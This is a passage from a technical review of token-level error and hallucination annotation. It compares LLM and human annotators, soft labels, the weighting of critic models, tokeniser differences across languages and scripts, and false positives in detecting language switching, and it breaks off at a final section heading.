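Kasner and colleagues compared six language models from 2024 and early 2025 with human annotators on three tasks. The tasks were to find errors in short texts that language models had written from weather data, phone specifications and football results; errors in translations from English into nine languages; and propaganda techniques in news articles. Each model received the same guidelines as the human annotators and had to quote each span, choose a category and give a reason.

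For the texts written from data, the researchers recruited crowdworkers and tested 230 of them on five examples. The 50 who qualified had an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' own annotations. This was a high threshold, since the researchers' average F1 with one another on 12 texts was only 0.44. The other two tasks used existing annotations. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the six models.

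| Task | Texts | Human annotators | Categories | F1, categories must match | F1, any category | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts from data | 1,200 | Crowdworkers | 6 | 0.18–0.33 | 0.35–0.46 | 0.11–0.27 |
| Translations | 2,854 | Professional translators | 2 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.01–0.13 |
| Propaganda | 100 | Experts | 18 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.17–0.34 | 0.07–0.20 |

These figures look poor, but people didn't agree much either. The researchers' gamma with one another was 0.40, and the propaganda experts' was 0.31 before they discussed their differences. On the texts from data, the three best models mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between pairs of crowdworkers. Ignoring which of the 18 propaganda categories was chosen at least doubles every model's F1, so much of that disagreement is about how to categorise a passage.

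Much of the disagreement over the translations is about how bad something has to be before it counts as an error. The translators marked nothing in 66% of texts, compared with 50% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and only 6% for Llama 3.3. Annotators can also notice different errors. In one Spanish translation, the human and OpenAI's o3-mini each made a reasonable complaint that the other missed. The human marked "nodó", a made-up verb for "nodded", as a major error, while o3-mini marked "deslumbramiento triste", a poor rendering of "a sad glint".

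To find out which annotations were correct, the researchers judged samples of them without knowing which model had made each one. They then used the same method to judge 108 human annotations of the texts from data.

| Annotator | Sample | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong category | Incorrect | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 108 | 49 | 4 | 17 | 31 | 7 |
| Three reasoning models | 54 | 33 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
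| Three other models | 54 | 19 | 5 | 6 | 24 | 0 |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rarely marked something that was not an error, while the crowdworkers did so 29% of the time. The samples are small, each annotation had only one judge, and the model samples contain equal numbers from each category, so the percentages won't hold for ordinary output. Still, the gap between 2 and 24 incorrect annotations is too large to be explained by sampling chance.

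Low agreement with one person is weak evidence that a model annotates badly. None of the 18 annotations sampled from o3-mini was plainly incorrect, yet its F1 against the crowdworkers was 0.33. Across all models, annotations that the researchers judged correct overlapped human ones by only 51%, or 24% if the categories had to match, so a perfect annotator would also score badly against these human labels.

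Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions annotators are given. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from the prompt, Llama 3.3's F1 against their own annotations fell from 0.20 to 0.11, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.25 to 0.20. The guidelines cover questions that no annotator could answer from the text alone, such as whether 10.71°C may be rounded to 11°C.

### Soft labels

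A soft label keeps the disagreement by recording the share of annotators who marked a token. If two out of three did, the soft label is 0.67. A majority vote would give a hard label of 1.

Mu-SHROOM, a competition at the SemEval-2025 workshop, used both soft and hard labels. Teams had to find hallucinated spans in language models' answers in 14 languages. The organisers gave each character a soft label equal to the share of annotators who had marked it, and a hard label of 1 if more than half had. They scored the teams' spans by intersection over union (IoU) with the hard labels. They also asked teams for a probability for each character and measured the rank correlation between these probabilities and the soft labels. Annotators often disagreed about the spans, and the organisers considered this one of the main difficulties of the task.

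The two scores measure different things. Suppose two annotators mark "born in 2002" and a third marks only "2002". The majority label covers all 12 characters, so a system that marks only the year gets an IoU of 0.33. A system that gives the year a high probability and "born in" a somewhat lower one does well on the other score, because it ranks the characters as the annotators did.

Several teams used a group of models to imitate the group of annotators. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) describes a system in which one model proposes spans and three others vote on them. The system came first in Arabic and Basque. The vote can remove a wrongly flagged span, but it can't add one that the first model missed. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes an entry in which several models with different roles annotate in parallel, so any of them can contribute a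 span. The team left better handling of disagreements between the models to future work.

A detector can learn from soft labels directly. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a token labelled 0.67 gives the lowest loss, 0.64, when the detector also outputs 0.67. An output of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.54. With a hard label of 1, the same output of 0.99 would give a loss close to zero, so hard labels push a detector towards certainty on tokens the annotators disagreed about.

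With more than two options, the share of the most popular one leaves something out. Mickus and colleagues define two measures, where $p_y$ is the share of annotators who chose option $y$:

$$\text{dissensus} = 1 - \max_y p_y, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y$$

Suppose annotators choose between "Supported", "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information". Splits of 60/40/0% and 60/20/20% both have a dissensus of 0.4, but the second has a higher entropy (0.95 versus 0.67) because the minority votes are divided between two labels.

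However, soft labels mix different kinds of disagreement. In the "born in 2002" example, all three annotators agree that the date is wrong, but only two of them marked "born", so its label is 0.67. If two annotators thought the date was wrong and the third thought it was right, "born" could get the same label. A probe trained on such labels can't distinguish disagreement about whether a fact is wrong from disagreement about which tokens to mark.

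### Weighting several models

Annotation by models is cheap enough to repeat. Kasner and colleagues paid about $500 per thousand texts for crowdworkers and $3.60 for o3-mini. TokenHD, the detector of Min and colleagues, gets its soft labels from repeated annotation by several critic models. If $a_i^{(k,c)}$ is 1 when model $k$ marks token $i$ in its critique number $c$, the model's average over $C$ critiques is

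$$\bar{a}_i^{(k)} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} a_i^{(k,c)}$$

Averaging smooths out a model's inconsistency, but a mistake that the model makes every time survives.

The label for the token is then a weighted sum over the models, $\sum_k w_k \bar{a}_i^{(k)}$. The weights add up to 1. Min and colleagues choose them to minimise the squared difference from reference scores $s_i$ on a small validation set:

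$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big(s_i - \sum_{k} w_k\,\bar{a}_i^{(k)}\Big)^2\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in a solution and the average runs over solutions. The weights came out at about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for QwQ-32B, which leaves about 0.01 for the small DeepSeek model.

Suppose o4-mini marks a token in two of three critiques, GPT-4.1 marks it every time, and the other two never do. The weighted label is $0.60 \times 0.67 + 0.30 = 0.70$. With equal weights it would be 0.42, below the usual cutoff of 0.5, because two weak models failed to notice the error. The same effect shows up in the quality of the labels on solutions that contain errors, measured as token F1 in percent against the reference labels:

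| Models combined | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.2 | 78.2 |
| Without DeepSeek | 66.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini only | 70.0 | 78.8 |

o4-mini alone scored between 68 and 76 on the four mathematics benchmarks, so an equal vote among all four models did worse than the best single model. Learning the weights fixes this, largely by setting them near zero for the weak models, which add nothing to GPT-4.1 and o4-mini combined.

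The weights also prevent the other models from changing which side of 0.5 a label falls on unless o4-mini's own critiques conflict. The label is at least 0.60 if o4-mini marks a token in every critique, and at most 0.40 if it marks it in none. Some of the improvement over o4-mini alone may therefore come from asking it several times.

### Agreement on the same mistake

Combining annotators works best when their mistakes are independent. If each of three annotators is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 90% of the time. When all three agree, they are wrong in 1.5% of cases.

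Now suppose that half of each annotator's mistakes come from cases that every annotator gets wrong, such as a correct but obscure name that no search confirms. These make up 10% of all cases. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 87% of the time, and adding more annotators cannot raise this above 90%. About 14% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, and a study that treats unanimity as proof would count these errors among its most reliable labels.

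Language models are likely to make the same mistakes because they are trained on similar text, and often on each other's output. TokenHD's reference scores came from GPT-5 and o3, and o4-mini and GPT-4.1 together received 90% of the weight. All four are OpenAI models. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 may have received that weight because they found more errors, or partly because they tend to label text the way the reference models do. Human raters gave the reference labels for mathematics and science an average of 4.6 out of 5, which makes a large shared mistake unlikely. But the raters had help from another language model, and they were judging spans that had already been marked. It is easier to confirm a mark than to notice a missing one.

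Disagreement among models also does not reliably show where people would disagree. Mickus and colleagues tested 29 small models on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which many people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the entropy of the models' judgements with that of the human judgements. On one part of the data, the rank correlation was 0.28 for a group of BERT models and 0.22 for models of about a billion parameters. On another part, the correlations were 0.00 and 0.16, respectively. Current models are far larger and may do better, but a team that uses a panel of models to find contested cases should first check whether people disagree on the same cases.

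### Keeping disagreement or resolving it

Resolving disagreement is most justified for facts that someone can check, such as the year a novelist was born. If two annotators agree on a label but the third has found a birth record that contradicts it, the majority label is wrong, and so is a soft label of 0.67. It is therefore more sensible to compare the evidence than to count votes. Studies that look for the token at which an answer becomes false need labels resolved this way. They also need a fixed rule for where a false span begins and ends, because averaging the labels of annotators who mark spans differently gives intermediate values to words like "born" that nobody thinks are false.

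For judgements such as whether a text is misleading or manipulative, there may be no record to check the label against. Mickus and colleagues note that differences in expertise and culture can also divide annotators. A majority vote gives a 2–1 split the same label as a unanimous decision, so the minority's reading disappears from the data. If researchers want to know whether a model's internal signals follow human judgement, the split is part of what they are trying to explain, and soft labels are the better choice.

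To compare detectors, researchers should score each one against every annotator separately. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators*, did this with 14 ways of finding translation errors, including signals from inside the translation models, across 12 translation directions. They conclude that evaluation against a single annotator is brittle. If one detector beats another on every annotator's labels, the result doesn't depend on one person's habits, though it could still depend on a mistake all the annotators make.

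A third policy is to discard contested examples, which suits training better than testing. Min and colleagues drop a training sample if no token in it reaches a combined score of 0.5. This removes unreliable labels, but it also loses some real errors that only one critic was good enough to find. The same filter on a test set would remove the hardest cases and make every detector look better than it is.

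## How languages and scripts are split into tokens

Even when annotators agree on a label, the number of tokens it covers depends on the language. GPT-5's tokeniser uses about 1.2 tokens per word in English and about 9 in Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. If annotators mark the same false word in both versions of a sentence, they therefore label one or two tokens as positive in English and about nine in Amharic. This affects every average, maximum and window a study takes over tokens.

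### Tokens per word

In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted tokens per word for 11 tokenisers on FLORES-200+, a collection of sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages. The table shows four of them. GPT-5 and GPT-4o use the same tokeniser.

| Language | Script | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
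| French | Latin | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
| Swahili | Latin | 1.87 | 2.08 | 2.12 | 2.51 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2.26 | 2.55 | 2.64 | 2.93 |
| Zulu | Latin | 2.75 | 3.18 | 3.16 | 3.59 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 8.97 | 3.04 | 3.74 | 6.45 |
| N'Ko (West Africa) | N'Ko | 10.87 | 10.73 | 10.87 | 7.47 |

A language that is rare in a tokeniser's training corpus gets few long tokens. Because the vocabulary has a fixed size, improving tokenisation for one language usually worsens it for another. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokeniser that had the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's but needed more tokens in 44 languages. After its builders tripled the training text for those languages, it needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's in 33 of them but began to need more in eight others, including Greek, Finnish and Korean.

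Amharic's high token counts come from poor coverage of its script, not from the script itself. Llama 3.1 needed 11.9 tokens per Amharic word and Llama 4 needs 3.7, a drop that Somide attributes to deliberate choices about vocabulary size and training data. Script still affects token counts for languages that tokenisers cover badly. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Tamasheq, a Saharan language, takes far fewer tokens in Latin letters than in its own Tifinagh script.

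Latin letters don't guarantee a low token count. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with added marks, had the highest count relative to English of any language tested on GPT-4o's tokeniser. Having many speakers doesn't guarantee a low count either. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Claude's token counts exceeded the median model's by 92% in German but by only 11% in Bulgarian, which has fewer speakers.

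Rich inflection also raises the token count. A Ukrainian noun or verb has many forms, most of them rare, and tokenisers split rare forms into pieces. On the same 100 Ukrainian legal documents, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) measured 2.43 tokens per word for Llama 4 and 3.90 for Qwen 3. Inflection also puts more meaning inside each word. The Turkish word "evlerimizde" means "in our houses". If the houses belong to someone else, the error is in the middle of the word, and token boundaries may not match the suffix that means "our".

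Tokens per word exaggerates the difference for such languages because they need fewer words to express the same thing. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, found that GPT-4o's tokeniser uses 2.33 tokens per Turkish word and 1.24 per English word, a ratio of 1.88. On parallel sentences, which have the same meaning in both languages, Turkish took only 1.43 times as many tokens. *Inherited Weights* (2026) avoids word counts altogether by comparing versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

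$$P = \frac{\text{tokens in the version in language } \ell}{\text{tokens in the English version}}$$

A low token count can also be an artefact, because some tokenisers replace text they can't represent with a single "unknown" token. *Inherited Weights* leaves out results for one Brazilian tokeniser because it replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts this way. The same problem may explain a result in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*. Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes 19 times as many tokens as English with the GPT-2 tokeniser but fewer than half as many as English with multilingual BERT's, which also has an unknown token. If so, the model receives the same token for many different words, and no label on that token can distinguish them.

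### Missing spaces and broken characters

Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so there is no simple way to count words. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) counts tokens per character for these languages. Gemma 3 uses 0.37 tokens per Thai character, or one token for about 2.7 characters. Gubler points out that this can't be compared with a figure of 1.3 tokens per English word. It also doesn't mean that the tokens are Thai words, because a tokeniser can merge the end of one word with the start of the next when there is no space between them. A label on such a token covers parts of both words.

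At the other extreme, some tokens hold only part of a character. GPT-2's tokens average 1.7 bytes in Hindi, but a Devanagari character takes three bytes, so most of the tokens are unreadable fragments. Gemma 3's tokens average 9.3 bytes, or roughly three characters, so the problem mostly affects old tokenisers and poorly covered scripts.

Nine of Somide's 11 tokenisers use almost exactly 10.87 tokens per N'Ko word, which suggests that they have learned no useful N'Ko merges and fall back on single bytes. If so, about half of the tokens in an N'Ko text would be identical, because each N'Ko letter takes two bytes and the first byte is the same for every letter.

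When a tokeniser splits a character or word into several tokens, it is sensible to label the whole character or word and give all its tokens the same label. A probe should then read the activation at the last of these tokens, because a model that processes text from left to right has not received the complete character or word before that point.

### Effects on averages, maxima and windows

Suppose a test set has 100 English and 100 Amharic sentences, each 20 words long. GPT-5's tokeniser splits them into about 2,440 and 17,940 tokens, so 88% of the tokens are Amharic. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the English tokens and 5% of the Amharic ones, its false positive rate over all tokens is 4.5%, while the average of the two languages' rates is 3%. With Gemma 4's tokeniser, the overall rate would fall to 3.8% without any change in the detector's error rate for either language.

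Scoring by word would give the two languages equal weight here, but it needs a rule for combining the token scores within a word and a definition of a word in languages such as Thai. It would also give Turkish less weight than English for the same content. Scoring by character matches the spans that annotators mark, but a Chinese character carries much more meaning than a Latin letter, so Chinese would count for too little. When the question is whether a statement is false, it is usually fairest to score whole sentences or entities and average within each language first. This loses the position of the error, and the study still has to combine many token scores into one.

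Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in longer passages. If each token of a correct passage has a probability $q$ of scoring above the threshold, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 1\%$, this is about 18% for 20 tokens and 45% for 60. A detector could therefore raise more than twice as many false alarms on a translation that uses three times as many tokens as the original.

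Assuming that token errors are independent usually overstates the problem, because fragments of the same word tend to get similar scores. If the 60 tokens were 20 words of three fragments each, and the fragments of each word always went wrong together, the false-positive rate would stay at 18%. The real rate is probably between 18% and the figure calculated under independence, and a study can measure it by running the detector on correct passages.

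Averaging token scores doesn't produce more false alarms simply because a passage is longer, but it can hide errors. If one token scores 0.9 and 19 others score 0.1, the mean is 0.14. If 59 others score 0.1, the mean falls to 0.11. If the wrong word is also split, so that three of the 60 tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the mean stays at 0.14.

Setting a separate threshold for each language can correct for the effect of token count on the maximum score. To bring the false alarm rate for 60 tokens back to 18%, the false alarm rate per token has to fall to about 0.33%. The higher threshold will miss more real errors in that language, so languages with equal false alarm rates may not be equally protected. Setting each threshold also requires enough correct text. With 100 passages and a true false alarm rate of 18%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 26%. A threshold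 set on short passages will be too low for long ones, and a passage that mixes languages has no obvious threshold.

Fixed windows have the opposite problem, because they hold less text when a language is split into more tokens. LEMON, the hallucination monitor of Bar-Shalom and colleagues, scores eight tokens at a time. With GPT-5's tokeniser, eight tokens hold about 6.6 English words but less than one Amharic word, so an Amharic window can't contain both a name and the claim about it. A limit of 512 tokens keeps about 420 words of an English document and 57 of an Amharic one. Defining windows by words or characters solves this, but the windows then contain different numbers of tokens, which brings back the problem with maxima.

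Parallel text helps separate these effects from differences in content. It works less well for hallucinations, because a model that answers the same question in two languages may invent different things. Experimenters can instead plant the same error in both versions, though planted errors may not resemble the ones a model makes itself.

### Serbian in two alphabets

Serbian is an unusually good test case because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert between the two without losing anything. Karne (2026) used this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* to change the script while keeping the words and meaning the same.

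Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, together with paraphrases and unrelated sentences of similar length. For each text, Karne recorded which SAE features were active at the last token in every layer of Gemma-3-27B. The overlap between two texts is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one.

| What differs | Texts compared | Average overlap |
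|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

Changing the alphabet had less effect than rewording an English sentence. The last two rows are good evidence that some features follow meaning, since the texts compared in each row differ in script, language and wording.

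The two forms of Serbian also differ in length, at 1.98 tokens per word in Latin script and 2.26 in Cyrillic. To test whether this affects the overlap between the two forms, Karne correlated each sentence's overlap with its number of extra Cyrillic tokens. The correlation was −0.17, so the token difference accounts for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. Karne concludes that tokenisation is not a meaningful cause of the pattern.

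That conclusion is reasonable for features at the end of a sentence, but it may not hold inside words. The last token is usually a full stop, which is the same in both scripts, and by then the model has had the whole sentence to combine the fragments. An effect that lowers the overlap of all sentences equally would also not show up in the correlation.

The alphabet affected individual features more. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic descriptions referred to content. If a description is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often the features were inactive on those versions.

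| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One feature, described as "Olympic athletes", was inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but active on the other three versions. The selection favours English and Russian, so the measured gap between those languages and Serbian is probably too large. It doesn't favour either form of Serbian, so the difference between the two forms (25.6% and 34.6%) is more reliable.

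Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training. This would explain the inactive features, but it could also explain the extra tokens. Karne didn't test whether heavily split sentences have more inactive features. Either way, a separate threshold for Cyrillic can't recover these features, because their value is exactly zero.

### Features per token in Tiny Aya

Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes SAEs trained on Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages. On FLORES sentences in 61 languages, the number of active features per token at one late layer averaged about 645 in Irish, 143 in English and 90 in Gujarati. Without Irish and Welsh, which are extreme cases, the highest average is still about 2.4 times the lowest.

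Finer word splitting does not appear to explain these differences in the number of features per token. Cohere Labs found a rank correlation of −0.16 between how finely a language is split and its feature count, and the languages of India, which Tiny Aya's tokeniser splits most, had some of the lowest counts.

This is good evidence against that explanation. But fine splitting could also lower the count by spreading the same content over more tokens. When the researchers counted features per character instead, Gujarati rose from last place to about the middle, with 74, while European languages generally had about 30 and Irish had 223. Gujarati's rank therefore depends on the unit, while Irish is high on both. The tokeniser splits Irish slightly more finely than English, so the researchers don't rule out an effect there. Since the sentences are translations of one another, counting all feature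 activations per sentence would compare equal content and avoid the choice between tokens and characters.

The high Irish count distorted another result. The team called a feature language-specific if at least 60% of its activity was in one language. Irish accounted for 752 of the 941 features that met this threshold. When the team gave every language the same total activity before applying the threshold, only 226 features qualified, and 93 of them were Irish. The same correction would suit any study that assigns features to languages by counting tokens.

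Nobody yet knows what a high count means for the model's behaviour. Cohere Labs doesn't claim that the model performs worse in languages with low counts. It measured only one layer, with one training run of each SAE.

### Changing the tokeniser

Comparing tokenisers is difficult because the models that use them also differ in size and training data. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training text, changing only the tokeniser. They tested the models on simple questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, and on altered versions with typos, missing accents or unusual formatting. They then measured what share of its original accuracy each model lost on the altered versions.

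The average loss ranged from 17% with a tokeniser called TokenMonster to 27% with Mistral's Tekken. Typing errors and similar noise caused a loss of 21% in the other languages and 15% in English. One cause is that a small change can alter every token in a phrase. Without its space, the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("number of days") is split by Llama 3.2's tokeniser into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The third token is also the Turkish word for "moon", so a researcher reading the tokens one by one could easily misinterpret a feature active on it.

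Larger models didn't solve the problem. With Llama 3.2's tokeniser, the loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. A low number of tokens per word didn't predict a small loss either. TokenMonster does well even though it splits Turkish words into 4.3 tokens on average and has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, built from English text, although its model was less accurate on the unaltered questions. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it does well because it splits the same word more consistently, but they can't confirm this because real tokenisers differ in several ways at once.

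In token-level studies, a new tokeniser can therefore change the model's behaviour as well as the positions of the labels. If a probe works better on one model than on another, the tokeniser may be the reason even if the labels were converted correctly. Training the same probe on all 14 models would test this more directly.

There may also be no tokeniser that suits every behaviour. In experiments on English, Wegmann and colleagues found that the best tokeniser settings for tasks about meaning differed from those for tasks about form, such as recognising an author's style. The rule for splitting text into rough words mattered most.

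### Arabic and English entity labels

*DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) compared an Arabic and an English model that label the names of people, places and organisations. The English tokeniser split words more often than the Arabic one, yet the Arabic model did worse, so the amount of splitting can't explain the gap. The models and datasets also differed, so it is hard to isolate any one cause, but individual examples show how labels go wrong.

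Younes attached each word's label to its first token. The Arabic words for "Catalan" and "Katanga", a place name in the training data, both start with a token that reads "Kat", so that token has the label "location" in one sentence and "not an entity" in another. Younes used BERT-type models, which process text in both directions, so the activation at "Kat" can reflect the rest of the word, unlike in a model that processes text only from left to right.

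Preparing the text can create similar ambiguity before the tokeniser runs. For example, removing a small vowel mark makes one Arabic form of "Spanish" look the same as "Spain". The annotator's label may be correct for the original word, but the model has to infer from context which word was meant.

Other apparent errors came from the annotation scheme. In the IOB2 scheme, the first word of every name gets a label starting with B, for "beginning", and the remaining words get I, for "inside". The older IOB1 uses B only when a name directly follows another of the same type. One sentence in the Arabic data had I on the first word of a person's name, which is valid in IOB1. The model predicted B, as IOB2 requires, so the scoring program counted a correct prediction as a false positive.

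Converting both sets of labels to spans before comparing them would remove this error, provided that the program reads each set under its own scheme. If the program treats every I at the start of a name as a beginning, it can recover the name in this sentence. But if two people's names are side by side and the second lacks its B, the program will merge them into one.

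## False positives in multilingual text

A Hebrew reply about programming will probably contain the word "Python" in Latin letters. A detector for unwanted language switching, also called language confusion, may flag the word, although a Hebrew-speaking programmer would write it the same way. Unwanted switching is a useful case to study because part of the detection is easy. The Unicode standard gives every character a number and mostly groups characters by script, so a program can distinguish Hebrew letters from Latin ones almost perfectly, but it can't determine from the script alone whether the Latin letters are a mistake.

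### Innocent text that looks like a switch

The German word "die", a form of "the", is also an English word, so a program that searches German replies for English words will flag ordinary sentences, and an English word list for violent language may flag them too. Shared fragments of words cause similar errors in statistical detectors. For *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), Caswell, Breiner and colleagues collected web text with a language identifier that relies on short character sequences. Half of the text it labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, was English sentences containing "essay" at least three times, because sequences such as "essa" and "ess" are very common in Oromo.

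Names and borrowed words also cause errors. In *CS-YODAS* (2026), a language model searched speech transcripts for mixed-language passages, and the most common false positives were transcription errors, proper nouns and cognates (related words that look alike in two languages). *OLA* (2026) gives Korean examples that a script check can't separate because they use only Korean letters. The Korean spelling of "social media" is an established loanword, while a Korean spelling of "mindfulness" is an awkward transliteration. Models also tend to add the English or Chinese form after a Korean word too often. A label on a single addition can't record this fault, because the problem is how often the additions occur.

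Some requests require a second language. A user may ask in English for an explanation of a Chinese poem, or in Arabic for a Python program, and a good answer has to quote the poem or include the code.

The language of a very short string is hard to identify, even when the candidate languages are clearly distinct. *Loanword or Switch?* (Savelyev, 2026) ran a 200-language identifier on two-word Kazakh phrases. The identifier labelled the phrase for "deep thought" as Kyrgyz and another phrase as Ukrainian. A single token usually contains less evidence of its language than a two-word phrase.

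For behaviours other than language switching, false positives may come from a definition based on English. Suppose a study counts phrases like "I think" as signs of uncertainty. Japanese speakers often end a statement with *to omoimasu*, literally "I think", to be polite. An annotator who translates the definition word for word will mark confident statements as uncertain, and a better language identifier won't help. The guidelines need examples in each language, chosen by a fluent speaker.

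### Russian loanwords in Kazakh

Savelyev wanted to collect messages that mix Kazakh and Russian, which both use the Cyrillic alphabet. The first rule he tried flagged any message that contained both a specifically Kazakh letter and a specifically Russian one, which matched 27,628 of 241,576 Telegram messages. Savelyev checked these by hand and kept 460, so the rule's precision was about 1.7%.

Most of the others were Kazakh messages with Russian loanwords. In "kachestvosy zhaqsy" ("its quality is good"), the noun is Russian but has a Kazakh ending, so Savelyev's annotation guideline counts the message as Kazakh. A message counts as mixed only if it changes language between clauses, for example by praising a courier in Russian and then adding in Kazakh that the delivery was on time.

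Savelyev labelled a set of messages under this guideline and compared several systems on 461 of them, including 161 mixed ones.

| System | Precision on mixed messages | Recall on mixed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Lingua, a general language identifier | 0.768 | 0.988 |
| HeLI identifier on pieces of 2–3 words | 0.925 | 0.689 |
| The same, with single words added | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| Classifier using three-character sequences | 0.942 | 0.708 |
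| Fine-tuned XLM-R language model | 0.950 | 0.950 |

With single words added, HeLI detected 14 more genuine switches and eight more false ones. Removing shared loanwords before running HeLI made its overall score slightly worse, so a list of loanwords wasn't enough.

Savelyev concludes that the main problem is how annotators distinguish loanwords from switches, not the choice of model. The letter rule is evidence that this distinction matters. But XLM-R found far more switches than the character-sequence classifier after learning from the same labels, so the model matters too once the distinction is clear. Savelyev was also the only annotator, and another Kazakh speaker might classify some messages differently, particularly those with a Russian noun that has no Kazakh ending.

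### What a 1% false positive rate means

Suppose 1 token in 1,000 belongs to an unwanted switch, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 tokens, it catches 95 of the 100 switched tokens and wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900. Its precision is $95/1{,}094$, or about 9%. Caswell and colleagues give the general formula, where $x$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate:

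$$\text{precision} = \frac{xr}{xr + (1-x)f}$$

Perfect recall would raise precision to only 9.1%. Precision would reach 90% only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.01%, or one negative token in 10,000.

A base rate of 1 in 1,000 is realistic. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, measured language confusion in several models before training them to avoid it. In Llama-3.1-8B's Korean replies, about 0.16% of words were in an unwanted language, not counting English, and these words appeared in 9% of the replies. On a better model, the same detector would be less precise. Its precision would fall below 1% if only 1 token in 10,000 were an unwanted switch.

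False positives are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose they all fall in the tenth of the text that contains names, loanwords and quotations. The false positive rate is then 10% in that tenth and zero elsewhere. If true switches are equally common throughout the text, fewer than 1% of the flags in that tenth are correct, while all the flags elsewhere are. Testing the detector only on the other nine tenths would reveal none of its false positives.

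Caswell and colleagues calculate an extreme case in which 10,000 of 100 billion web pages are in a rare language, and a language identifier has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. It would find 9,900 of those pages, along with about 10 million wrong ones. Their own identifier had a median F1 of 96.8% on test data with equal amounts of each language. But when it was used on real web pages, people judged only around 5% of the text it collected for many less common languages to be in the right language.

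The same calculation raises doubts about Savelyev's larger collection. XLM-R wrongly flagged about 8 of the 300 unmixed test messages (2.7%) as mixed, and it flagged 16,364 of the 331,468 messages and reviews in the collection. If its test error rates also apply there, about 8,600 of those flags are false, and its precision is about 47% instead of 95%. The collection is mostly Russian, which may be easier to classify than Kazakh with loanwords, so the true precision could be higher. Savelyev warns that the test result may not apply to the collection.

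### Word lists in many languages

Caswell and colleagues cleaned up their collection by compiling word lists for about 500 languages and filtering the text by whole words. An English sentence about essays may share character sequences with Oromo, but few of its words will be on an Oromo list. They also trained a stronger identifier, and together these methods raised median precision from 5.5% to 71.2%.

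Researchers can use word lists to check flagged words in token-level studies. If a detector flags "die" in a German reply, finding the word in a German word list shows that the flag is weak evidence of a switch to English. The same check can miss a real switch to the English verb "die", so researchers still need to read the surrounding words. Closely related languages are the hardest to tell apart. Caswell and colleagues give the example of Nigerian Pidgin, which shares so much with English that language identifiers often confuse the two.

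Filters for toxic language need a separate list for each language because a word that is harmless in one can be offensive in another. The Spanish word "negro" is the ordinary name for the colour black, but an English list may include it as a racial term. The filter therefore has to identify the language first, which is harder when a message is only a few words long, as toxic messages often are. If it gets the language wrong, it checks the message against the wrong list.

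### Detectors for unwanted switching

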